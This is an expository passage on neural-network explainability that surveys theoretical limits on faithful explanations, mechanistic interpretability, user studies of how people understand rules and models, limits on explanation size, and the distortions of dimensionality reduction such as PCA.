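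The definition of good performance also matters. A model that predicts a thousand tosses of a fair coin can do no better than give heads and tails equal chances every time. Its surprise is 1,000 bits, which is about the complexity of the tosses, so the theorem puts almost no limit on how short the explanation can be. The short explanation "heads and tails are always equally likely" in fact explains the model completely. Suzuki and Wang avoid this case by defining good performance as low surprise. They also show that surprise need not be close to complexity by describing an environment in which the only right answer is one long string with no pattern. A chatbot's task lies between these two cases, since many different replies to a message may be acceptable but a date or a chemical formula is either right or wrong.

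For short outputs, the theorem may require very little explanation. An output's complexity cannot be much greater than its length, because a program can always contain the output and print it. Four bits are enough to name one of ten digits, so the theorem requires at most about four bits of explanation for a single image, and the constant may reduce that to zero. If we treat 10,000 images as one input, the minimum could be as high as about 33,000 bits, or some 850 words of English. It could also be much lower, and nobody can calculate it, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge.

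A chatbot's 500-word reply has a complexity of at most about 500 words, so the theorem cannot rule out a complete explanation of that reply that is no longer than the reply. The limit can be much higher for a model that generates images. An uncompressed colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 6.3 million bits, equivalent to about 160,000 words. The limit can also rise if the explanation must cover what happens inside the model, because the internal values then count as part of the output.

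The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, so it does not apply to one that gives a probability of 0.70 where the model gives 0.71. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a related result for models that always give the same output for the same input. It shows that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must disagree with it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation would provide a program for the model shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. The result does not establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong or whether those errors matter to anyone. Most people would accept an explanation of the digit classifier that failed only on images of static.

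Rao also describes approximating a function by dividing the space of inputs into small cells and listing one answer for each, so that the reader doesn't have to calculate anything. With ten steps along each dimension, a function of two numbers needs 100 entries, but the digit classifier, which takes 784 inputs, would need 10<sup>784</sup>. The classifier has only 13,002 parameters because it calculates each answer as needed instead of storing it. For a description to be compact, the reader therefore has to either do some of that calculation or accept a description that covers less of the function.

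### One output or one part

A person whose loan application was rejected by a model usually wants to know only about that decision. Rao concludes that an explanation that only has to hold near one input can be much simpler than one that has to hold everywhere. Even the simpler explanation has to leave things out, because a list of every multiplication would not help anyone understand why the digit classifier chose a 3.

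One common solution is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the answer. A saliency map for the digit classifier contains 784 numbers, but the reader sees them as one picture. Such pictures can be misleading. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay critical of much work on explaining networks, cites a 2020 experiment in which researchers replaced the contents of a network's layers with random values. Some saliency methods still produced nearly the same pictures, so those pictures could not have shown what the network had learned.

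Even a good explanation of one output may not apply to the next. The classifier might recognise one 3 by its open left side and another by the absence of a stroke that would make it an 8. A reader who sees ten such explanations will probably start to form a general rule, although each was meant to cover only one case.

Engineers more often want to know about an internal part, because they may be able to monitor or change it. The reader then needs to know what activates the part and what its activity causes. A convincing account of what activates a part can still be wrong. In a 2021 study that AI Frontiers describes, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found a clear pattern. When they used a different collection of texts, the same neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences.

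Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out three conditions for saying that a pattern of activation represents something. Suppose someone claims that a pattern in the digit classifier represents a closed loop. First, the pattern has to contain information about whether the image has a loop. Second, the network has to use this information, so that its answers get worse if a researcher erases it. Third, copying the pattern from an image of an 8 into the network's processing of a 3 should make the network more likely to behave as if the 3 had a loop. The explanation "this neuron responds to loops" covers only the first condition and gives the reader no reason to think that the neuron affects the answer.

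Understanding one part of a network well may also take more work than its size suggests. DeepMind researchers spent months in 2023 finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they slightly changed the task's format, those components accounted for less of the model's performance, so other parts must have contributed too.

### How the network came to be

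With fewer than 100 lines of code, a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued that the code is far easier to understand than the trained network. They suspected that the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists might learn more from the rules by which brains develop and learn than from the properties of the finished brain.

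Their argument is strongest when someone wants to know why a network has its abilities. A person can understand that the digit classifier recognises 7s because it learned from labelled examples, without looking at its weights. The training process can also explain mistakes, such as the pneumonia model's low risk ratings for patients with asthma. A doctor can understand that explanation at once, and it suggests what to fix.

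But the code is short partly because most of what the network learns comes from the data. The 60,000 training images of digits contain about 47 million pixel values, over 3,000 times as many numbers as the trained classifier has. If someone also recorded the arbitrary starting settings and the order of the examples, a computer could repeat the training and recover the exact weights. The code, the data and those records would be a completely faithful explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense, but much longer than the weights.

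Without the data, the training code describes how to make many possible networks. The same code could train a classifier on correctly labelled digits or on data in which someone had swapped the labels on half the 4s and 9s. A reader who knows the training process can therefore form reasonable expectations about a network, but has to test the finished network to check them.

### Can a mechanism fit in a paragraph?

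Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find which parts of a network carry out a task and trace the steps from input to output. AI Frontiers argues that it is probably the wrong approach for large models because they are complex systems in which huge numbers of components affect one another through many weak connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists do not track individual air molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up the contributions of individual neurons.

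The essay then notes that the weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, while people want an explanation that fits in short-term memory, perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. A terabyte is a billion kilobytes. If a paragraph captured what such a model does, engineers could presumably build a much smaller model that did the same. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued similarly in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians in images, people would have solved the problem long before.

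Any summary short enough to read will keep the common patterns and drop the rare cases. According to AI Frontiers, much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones. The essay also reports that in March 2025, Google DeepMind gave lower priority to its leading method for dividing activations into features, after the method did worse than a simple alternative at detecting harmful requests.

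Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend mechanistic explanation, although they do not respond to the essay. They argue that because trained networks can answer questions that were not in their training data, the networks must have learned regularities as well as memorising examples, and regularities make a shorter description possible. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of a pendulum's positions. They accept that networks also memorise some answers and sometimes rely on collections of faulty shortcuts, for which there may be no equation.

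They also want more from an explanation than correct outputs. A person can multiply a number by 9 by adding nine copies of it together, or by multiplying it by 10 and subtracting the number once. Both methods give the same result, so nobody could tell from the results which one a network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. An engineer could work out which step to change only from an explanatorily faithful explanation.

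One answer to the problem of size is that explanations can have different levels of precision. Pushing a model's behaviour roughly in one direction requires less detail than guaranteeing that the model is safe, and nobody needs to fit all of a model's terabytes into one paragraph. This is a good defence of explaining only part of a network. A mechanic can explain a car's brakes briefly, without explaining the radio, even though the whole car is complicated.

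Fully reverse engineering a large model requires a much stronger assumption, which nobody has shown to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it strong explanatory optimism, the view that people could understand everything important to a network's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. The weak version is that people could understand most of the important behaviour under the same conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both as conjectures, without arguing for either, and hold that mechanistic interpretability will face insurmountable obstacles if even the weak one is false.

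Rare cases are a problem for partial explanations, but also for representation engineering, the alternative that AI Frontiers recommends. Researchers who use this method look for patterns of activity across many neurons that go with something like honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. This spares the reader the details of individual neurons. But "honesty" also summarizes many different situations, and in an unusual one the pattern may not behave as its name suggests.

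### Predicting an algorithm from its concept

People often predict the behaviour of things they could not build or repair. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can do the same with the algorithms that order social media posts. They assigned each of 1,250 people in the United States to one of 25 ranking algorithms, with about 50 people per algorithm.

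Participants first saw a feed of political posts, sorted from the algorithm's highest-ranked to its lowest-ranked. Nobody told them how the ranking worked. They then practised by choosing which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each choice whether they were right. In the final test they did the same without feedback. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time.

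Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if the concept behind the ranking met three conditions:

- It had to be available, meaning that it comes to mind easily. People readily think of the number of likes, but few would think of the share of punctuation marks that are commas.
- It had to be compact, meaning that a person can treat it as one chunk. Writing quality meets this condition, while "likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views" does not.
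- It had to be aligned, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. A ranking by likes is aligned until someone adds random errors to the counts.

None of these conditions is about how complicated the algorithm is. One of the five algorithms that met all three used GPT-4o, a large language model, to rate how factual each post sounded. Another put the newest posts first. The 20 algorithms that failed at least one condition included one that counted first-person pronouns, which takes only a few lines of code.

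Participants' predictions were right 85 percent of the time when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54 percent of the time when it did not. They were right 79.6 percent of the time for the least predictable algorithm that met the conditions, and 61.6 percent for the most predictable of the others. The three-way interaction between the conditions was statistically significant, but no single condition or pair had a significant effect.

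Part of this result is unsurprising because, under the condition of alignment, a person who has found the right concept and applies it exactly as the algorithm does must predict correctly. The more informative findings are that many people found the concept by looking at examples, and that large language models did not prevent this. Most of those who failed had never found the right concept. Participants whose description of the algorithm matched it completely predicted correctly 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those whose description was completely wrong.

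Participants tended to look for familiar features even when those features were irrelevant. Among those whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44 percent thought it used them. When a simple theory failed during practice, some people added more features without deciding how to combine them. One participant thought the ranking had something to do with views, retweets, the date and whether the post mentioned Trump or Biden. A theory this vague is hard to disprove because some combination of those features can explain almost any ranking, but it is also hard to use for prediction.

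The test was easier than predicting a real feed. Each pair contained posts the algorithm ranked very differently, so participants faced no close calls. All the posts were about politics, the algorithms did not change over time or adapt to the user, and few of the algorithms resembled those used by large platforms. The 85 percent result therefore shows that people can grasp the general tendency of a complex algorithm, but it gives little idea of how well they would predict its borderline decisions.

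Participants could also predict correctly with a wrong theory. About 8 percent of all participants scored at least 80 percent with a description that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm. Many people assigned to the ranking by likes thought that replies, retweets or views played a role. This didn't lower their scores, because those numbers put the test pairs in exactly the same order. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns were almost always right because they gave lower ranks to posts that were 15 to 17 days old, and in this set of posts the dates happened to correlate with the pronouns. Their method would probably fail on posts from another month.

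The same can happen with a theory that sounds right. Rankings by writing quality and by lack of toxicity agreed on 85 percent of the pairs, so a participant could score well by looking for polite posts without noticing that the algorithm was rating the writing. GPT-4o's ratings of quality might also depend partly on politeness, length or spelling. The experiment could not show which, because participants saw only the posts and their order. To find out, a researcher would have to change one property of a post at a time or study the model's activations.

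Popowski and colleagues point out that predicting an algorithm's errors often requires some knowledge of what happens inside it. A doctor who predicted the pneumonia model's ratings from a familiar concept, the risk of death, would probably have been right about most patients and wrong about those with asthma. To expect the model's mistake, the doctor would have needed to know how the asthma patients in the training data had been treated, or how the model used a diagnosis of asthma.

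## Limiting the size of an explanation

Even a well-chosen explanation target can have more parts than a reader can hold in mind. A lender's model, for example, may use forty variables, many of which affect each other. Designers often set a maximum size in advance and make the explanation fit it. Some train a small model to use instead of a network, while others keep the network and describe it with a small model that gives similar answers.

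### Ways to set a limit

The most direct way to limit the size of an explanation is to limit the number of variables. A sparse model uses only a few of the available variables, such as three of the lender's forty. If a model adds up separate contributions, an explainer can also leave the model unchanged and list only the largest contributions to a decision.

A rule list is a series of rules that the reader tries in order: if the applicant has missed more than two payments, reject; otherwise, if debts take up less than 30 percent of income, approve; otherwise, reject. Designers can limit the number of rules, though a reader who reaches the fifth rule has to know that the first four did not apply. They can also limit the depth of a decision tree, which is the largest number of questions on the way to a decision. A tree of yes-or-no questions with a depth of three has at most eight end points,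 and each further level can double that number.

Researchers often set these limits very low. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a user study of explanation types, used trees of depth 2 or sums of three factors as its simple explanations, and trees of depth 3 or sums of six factors as its complex ones. Each explanation matched the AI's predictions 90 percent of the time, so even a participant who followed one perfectly would have mispredicted the AI in one case out of ten.

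Designers can also limit the order of interactions. Two variables fit on a flat chart, with one along each axis and colour showing how much each combination adds to the prediction. Three variables would need a solid block of colour, whose inside nobody could see, or a stack of flat charts. Some models therefore contain a curve for each variable, a chart for each pair, and nothing else:

$$f(x) = \beta + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

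Here β is a starting value, each *f<sub>i</sub>* is the curve for one variable, and each *f<sub>ij</sub>* is the chart for one pair. With ten variables, there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs and 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 triples. Leaving out the triples therefore removes most of the possible interactions, including all the ones that are hard to draw.

Because the contributions add up, a reader can study the charts one at a time. If the pneumonia model had been of this kind, a doctor could have seen at once from the asthma chart that it treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. But 45 charts are still a lot. Each variable appears in nine of them, so to work out what happens when one variable changes, a reader has to check its curve and nine charts, then add ten numbers. Designers usually keep only a few of the strongest pairs. This approach is impractical for the digit classifier, because its pixels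 form over 300,000 pairs and a single pixel means very little.

### What makes rules slow to use

The "size" of an explanation can mean the number of lines, the length of each line or the number of unfamiliar ideas. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested which matters most. They wrote rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants saw facts about an alien, a set of rules and a recommended meal or medicine, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

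The researchers recruited 600 people for six experiments and kept the 452 who met their criteria, mainly by passing a practice test. The rules had two, six or ten lines, and each conclusion had two or five terms. Other experiments varied how often the rules repeated a condition and how many new concepts they introduced. For example, one set of rules defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then used the word in a later rule.

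*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a second set of experiments by many of the same researchers. They recruited 900 people and kept 367. This time, participants also had to predict recommendations and say whether an answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical models of how many more seconds a correct answer took with each addition to the rules.

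| Addition to the rules | Food, 2018 | Medicine, 2018 | Food, 2019 | Medicine, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One term in each conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts added the most time per item in every experiment, but Narayanan and colleagues describe extra lines as having the largest effect. This is true of their medicine experiments over the whole range tested, where eight extra lines added about 26 seconds and four extra concepts about 18. In 2019, four extra concepts added about 24 seconds and eight extra lines less than 10. Repeating a condition had no reliable effect in 2019, so repeating a familiar term is generally better than inventing a new one.

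Participants were also 8 to 15 seconds faster when "checking the news or coughing" was written out each time in the rules than when it was replaced by a name. This is consistent with the idea that chunks make things easier to remember, because a new name is not yet a chunk. Each alien had its own rules, so participants had to learn a definition, use it for one question and forget it. Someone who uses the same term every day might well be faster with the name.

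The changes affected accuracy much less. The researchers had asked participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded people who failed the practice questions, so the difficulty showed up mostly as extra time. In 2019, participants took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a change in the facts would change the answer than to predict a recommendation, and they got more of these questions wrong. Readers who can follow a set of rules for one case may therefore still struggle to work out what would have changed the answer.

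### When seeing the model hides its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a task closer to ordinary use than following rules about aliens. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted variables. Some saw a model with two variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the model's variables and predicted price. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the models predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so only the presentation of the model differed.

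In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, seeing a model's weights helped participants guess its predictions only when there were few weights. Participants who saw the weights of the two-variable model guessed best, and those who saw all eight weights guessed worse than people who saw none.

People did not use the model better when they could predict its prices more accurately. On ordinary apartments, those who saw the two-variable model with its weights followed its advice no more closely than those who saw the eight-variable model without its weights. Most would have done better to copy the model's price, which was more accurate on average than their own.

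The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment with 750 people had the same result, after the researchers divided all the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States.

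In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made a difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. To test this, they warned some of another 800 people that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but the difference essentially disappeared with it. This experiment used only the two-variable model, so even a very small explanation can apparently draw attention away from the case it is about.

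Visible weights can still help people look for mistakes. The researchers designed the strange apartment by looking at the weights and noticing how much an extra bathroom raised the model's predicted price. They had time to think about the model in general, while participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

Using more variables would not have prevented the mistake. The eight-variable model included the number of bedrooms, but weighted it separately from the number of bathrooms. To assign three bathrooms a lower value in a one-bedroom apartment, a model needs an interaction term for bedrooms and bathrooms. Most people can follow the apartment model's sum, but it leaves out the one term that matters for an unusual case.

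### How many concepts people accept

Explanations of image classifiers often use concepts such as "bed" or "sofa", each weighted for or against an answer. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which explaining the answer "bedroom" takes 37 concepts, with weights from +4.2 for a bed to −0.1 for a flower. Some methods use more than a thousand concepts.

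The researchers asked 125 people to look at photographs and tick which concepts were present. Three groups had 8, 16 or 32 concepts to check. A computer added up the weights of the ticked concepts for four possible answers, and participants then chose the answer they thought the classifier had given. A fourth group saw ten example images for each answer instead.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct answers |
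|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last column shows how often the participants' ticks gave the correct answer the highest score. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The researchers used only images for which ticking the concepts perfectly would lead to the right answer, so all the wrong answers in these groups came from mistakes in recognising concepts. Because the computer added up the scores, the experiment tested how well people search an image for things on a list, and hardly tested their memory.

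Participants then saw how often explanations of each length agreed with the classifier and chose the length they preferred. Of the participants, 33 percent chose 16 concepts, 28 percent chose 8, 21 percent chose 32, and only 6 percent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32 concepts, but this limit mainly reflects what people will accept. Recognition was already much worse at 16 concepts, and the number of correct answers hardly changed between 8 and 32.

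Later researchers have used these numbers as a standard. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that most of its explanations use eight concepts or fewer, and cites eight as the number that gave the highest accuracy in the earlier study. Eight did score highest, but by less than two percentage points, while individual participants typically differed by more than twenty. The better reason to prefer eight concepts is that people recognise more of them in less time. For models that work on tables of data, *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) notes that researchers still need to measure how explanation size affects people's performance.

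A longer explanation is often no more faithful to the network than a shorter one. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tested methods that search a network for concepts without using a list prepared by people. As the number of concepts grew, four methods improved only slightly or became less faithful on at least one measure. Two others improved steadily at first and then levelled off. An explainer can stop adding concepts when a method levels off, since more would give the reader extra work for almost no gain in faithfulness.

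### Equal size, different difficulty

Two explanations of the same length can also differ in how easy they are to understand. Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Unpacking Interpretability* using packing problems, in which a computer has to fit as much as possible into a few bins. Such problems often have several best solutions. In the main study, each problem had seven to nine items and four to six bins. The 73 participants saw pairs of equally good solutions to the same problem and chose the one they found easier to understand.

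People preferred solutions that resembled a simple strategy of starting with the largest bin, putting in the largest item that fits, and continuing. They also preferred bins with simple contents, and displays that sorted the items and bins by size. A typical difference in resemblance to the strategy lowered the odds that someone would choose the more complicated solution by 27 percent. The reduction was 21 percent for a typical difference in contents and 31 percent for a typical difference in sorting.

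The three properties together explained only about 8 percent of the variation in people's choices, which leaves much of what makes a solution seem clear unknown. The participants also only stated a preference, and nobody tested whether they understood the tidier solutions better. Still, sorting is worth trying because it does not affect faithfulness. A list of eight contributions to a loan decision is just as accurate sorted by size as in the order the lender's database stores them.

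### What the missing terms can change

Most other ways of shortening an explanation lose something. For example, the café model from earlier predicts sales from the weather, the day of the week and the school holidays. Suppose the owner calls in a second server whenever the model predicts more than 46 drinks an hour, and wants a simpler description of the model.

One description gives each variable a separate effect and leaves out all interactions. Another includes the three pairs and leaves out only the three-way interaction. If we choose the numbers in each description to make the squared errors as small as possible over the eight situations, the first starts at 30.625 drinks. It adds 10.625 for hot weather or subtracts it for cool, adds or subtracts 3.125 for weekends or weekdays, and adds or subtracts 0.625 for holidays or term. For a hot weekend during term, this gives

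$$30.625 + 10.625 + 3.125 - 0.625 = 43.75$$

The full model predicts 50. The table compares the predictions for hot weather, since no version comes near 46 drinks when it is cool.

| Situation | Full model | Separate effects only | Separate effects and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, term | 30 | 37.5 | 31.9 |
| Weekday, holidays | 40 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| Weekend, term | 50 | 43.8 | 48.1 |
| Weekend, holidays | 45 | 45.0 | 46.9 |

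According to the full model, the café needs a second server only on hot weekends during term. An owner who relied on the separate effects alone would never call one in. An owner who also used the pairs would call one in on those weekends, but would also pay for one on hot weekends in the holidays. Yet both descriptions do well on the usual measure. The separate effects account for 88 percent of the variation in the model's predictions. Adding the pairs raises this to 97 percent, with no prediction off by more than two drinks. Because this measure is an average, it cannot show whether a decision near the cut-off will stay the same.

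Listing only the strongest contributions can cause a similar problem even when there are no interactions. Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose total score is above zero. One applicant gets 9 points for income and loses 6 for a missed payment, then loses 2 each for a new bank account, a recent move and another loan application. The two largest contributions add up to 3, so a reader who sees only those would expect approval, but the full total is −3. Adding "everything else: −6" would correct the total and give the reader only one more item to remember.

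On real networks, limiting the size of an explanation can lose a lot of information. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, trained small networks on tables with 8 to 20 yes-or-no features and looked for the three features that best determined each network's answer. They then calculated how often the network gave different answers to two random cases that matched on those three features. This happened in 14 percent of pairs for a network that classified breast tumours, 25 percent for one that rated credit, and 33 percent for one that judged games of tic-tac-toe. Even if the features gave no information about the answer, the figure could be at most 50 percent.

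A reader who always chose the more common answer would do somewhat better than these figures suggest. If the network answers "yes" in a fraction *p* of the cases that match on the three features, it gives different answers to two such cases with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), while the reader is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. The reader's error is therefore between half the published figure and the full figure, which is about 16 to 33 percent for tic-tac-toe. The calculation also treats the features as independent, so some of the random cases may be combinations that rarely occur in real life.

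Choosing which features to keep is difficult too. If the answer follows an odd-number rule, like the hardest of the amoeba rules, no single feature helps on its own, so a method that adds the most helpful feature at each step can't tell which to pick. In tests on hidden rules of this type with two or more features, it found the right set in only 7 of 120 runs. Koriche and Bounia found the right set every time with a method that looks for combinations, but on five of their real datasets that method took between 4 and 41 minutes to choose five features, while the simpler one took a fraction of a second.

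### Can a short model be as accurate as a long one?

If a short model were as accurate as a network, people could use it instead and avoid most of these problems. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that this is often possible. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that perform about equally well on the same data. It tends to occur when the data are noisy, meaning that outcomes depend partly on things nobody recorded. For example, two people with identical loan applications may behave differently because one later loses a job, and no model of the applications can predict that.

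Noise makes it hard to tell good models apart, so a large and varied group of models will have nearly the best possible score. If simple functions can also approximate the complicated ones reasonably well, this group is likely to include some simple models. According to the paper, the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise.

The claim is therefore most convincing for tables of data on subjects such as credit, crime and health, where each column already means something and the outcomes are uncertain. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) also says that the evidence comes particularly from tabular data. The claim is less convincing for handwritten digits. Almost everyone agrees on what a clear 7 is, so there is little noise to hide the difference between a good model and a slightly worse one, and no short rule about pixels is likely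 to perform nearly as well as the classifier. The same is probably true of photographs and language.

When many short models perform well, people can choose among them. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish et al., 2026) presents a faster way to find nearly all the sparse decision trees that perform about as well as the best one. A hospital could then pick a tree whose questions make sense to its doctors, or reject every tree that predicts lower risk for patients because they have asthma, without losing much accuracy.

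The apartment experiments do not provide further evidence, because they did not test how accurate a short model can be. The models with two and eight variables were almost equally accurate, each explaining 82 percent of the variation in prices, but the researchers had deliberately given both the same weights for bathrooms and floor area to keep them similar.

Two equally accurate models can also give different answers. Suppose a network and a short rule list are each right about 85 percent of loan applicants. If they are wrong about different people, they disagree about 30 percent of all applicants. The rule list explains its own decisions completely faithfully, so a lender who switches to it can give every applicant the real reason. A lender who keeps the network but shows applicants the rule list could be giving up to 30 percent of them reasons for a decision the network did not make.

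## Drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions

The first hidden layer of the digit classifier turns each of the 60,000 training images into an activation of 16 numbers. To find out whether the 4s are close to the 9s, or whether some of the 7s form a separate group, a person needs to see all these activations together rather than a short list of rules. Researchers usually use dimensionality reduction for this, which replaces many-dimensional points with points in fewer dimensions, usually two, so that people can draw them. The drawing nearly always has some distortion, meaning that some distances on the page don't match those in the original space. Methods differ in which distances they distort.

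### Four points that do not fit on a page

In three dimensions, four points can all be the same distance apart, like the corners of a pyramid whose four faces are equilateral triangles. This is impossible on a flat page, where the longest of the six distances between four points is always at least √2 (about 1.41) times the shortest.

To prove this, start by showing that some three of the four points form an angle of at least 90°:

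- If the points are the corners of a four-sided figure without a dent, its angles add up to 360°, so at least one of them is 90° or more.
- If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, the three angles around that point add up to 360°, so at least one is 120° or more.
- If all four points lie on a line, some three of them form an angle of 180°.

Call this angle θ, the two sides that meet there *a* and *b*, and the side opposite *c*. The cosine of an angle of 90° or more is zero or negative, so

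$$c^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab\cos\theta \;\ge\; a^2 + b^2$$

Both *a* and *b* are at least as long as the shortest distance *m*, so *c*² is at least 2*m*², and *c* is at least √2 times *m*. No drawing method can do better than this limit, and a square reaches it exactly. The step about angles belongs to a more general result that Danzer and Grünbaum proved in 1962. *The right acute angles problem?* (2019) explains that any set of more than 2<sup>*d*</sup> points in *d* dimensions includes an angle greater than 90°.

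As the number of points in a flat drawing grows, so does the smallest possible ratio of the longest distance between them to the shortest. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists this minimum as about 1.62 for five points, 1.90 for six, 2 for seven and 2.25 for eight. For larger numbers, a lower bound comes from centring a disc on each of the *n* points, with a diameter equal to the shortest distance, *m*. The discs do not overlap, and together they fit in a region at most *D* + *m* across, where *D* is the longest distance. A circle has the largest area of any region of a given width, so *n* times *m*² is at most (*D* + *m*)², and the ratio *D*/*m* is at least √*n* − 1. A space of 784 dimensions can hold 785 points that are all the same distance apart, but in any flat drawing of them the longest distance is at least 27 times the shortest.

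The digit classifier's output layer has the same problem. A perfectly confident classifier would output 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine, so every image would land on one of ten equally spaced points. In a two-dimensional drawing, some pair of these points would have to be more than twice as far apart as another pair. A reader might then conclude that the network treats 3s as more similar to 8s than to 1s, when the difference comes only from drawing the points in two dimensions.

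People who use these drawings often accept wrong distances as long as each point stays next to its nearest neighbours, but a page may not have room for that either. Suppose a point has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other, and a drawing should put neighbours less than a centimetre apart and all other pairs at least a centimetre apart. With six points around a centre, at least two are separated by an angle of 60° or less, which puts them less than a centimetre apart, so the page has room for only five such neighbours.

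Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, studied how many dimensions are needed to keep neighbouring points close and others apart. They cite a 1989 proof that nearly all possible patterns of neighbours among *n* points need at least *n*/15 dimensions, which is over 600 for 10,000 points. But in most of those patterns, each point has about half of the others as neighbours, unlike in real data. When each point has only a few neighbours, the number of dimensions needed still grows with the number of points, but much more slowly. The theorems show that no method works for every dataset, but not how bad the drawing of a particular dataset will be.

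### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest common method, projects the points onto the two or three perpendicular directions along which they are most spread out.

1. Subtract the average of all the points from each point, which moves the centre of the cloud to zero.
2. Find the direction in which the points have the largest variance, meaning the largest average squared distance from the centre. This is the first principal component.
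3. Among all directions at right angles to it, find the one with the largest variance. This is the second.
4. Use each point's position along these two directions as its horizontal and vertical position on the page.

In a PCA drawing, each coordinate is a weighted sum of a point's original numbers, with the same weights for every point, so a point halfway between two others stays halfway between them. The drawing can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two points are at least as far apart as they look, and points that look close may be far apart. Suppose two activations differ by 3 along the first component, 4 along the second and a total distance of 12 across the remaining dimensions. Their real distance is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13, but a two-dimensional drawing shows √(9 + 16) = 5.

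PCA also gives the share of the total variance that the drawing keeps. The ten ideal output points vary equally in nine directions, so any two of these hold only 2/9 (22 percent) of the variance, and PCA gives no basis for choosing one pair over another. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, found that the first two components of a real classifier's outputs were not much better than the third.

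### Smooth curves from random steps

A plot that captures most of the variance can also mislead. Researchers sometimes use PCA to draw how a network changes during training, treating the full list of parameters at each moment as one point. The path is often a smooth curve, and the first two components account for most of its variance, so training appears to have taken place almost entirely in a plane.

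Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that completely random steps give almost the same picture. They simulated a walk of 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions and proved what PCA does to a very long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps. The *k*-th component holds a share of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

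of the variance. That is 61 percent for the first component and 15 percent for the second, so a flat drawing keeps 76 percent of the variance of a path that prefers no direction.

When PCA plots a random walk in many dimensions, the walk's position along component *k* after *t* of *n* steps is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*). The walk goes from one side to the other along the first component, and there and back along the second. Because cos 2*x* = 2cos² *x* − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Random steps in so many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so the walk hardly ever doubles back. PCA puts the early steps at one end and the late ones at the other, and a viewer may see a path that bends towards a goal.

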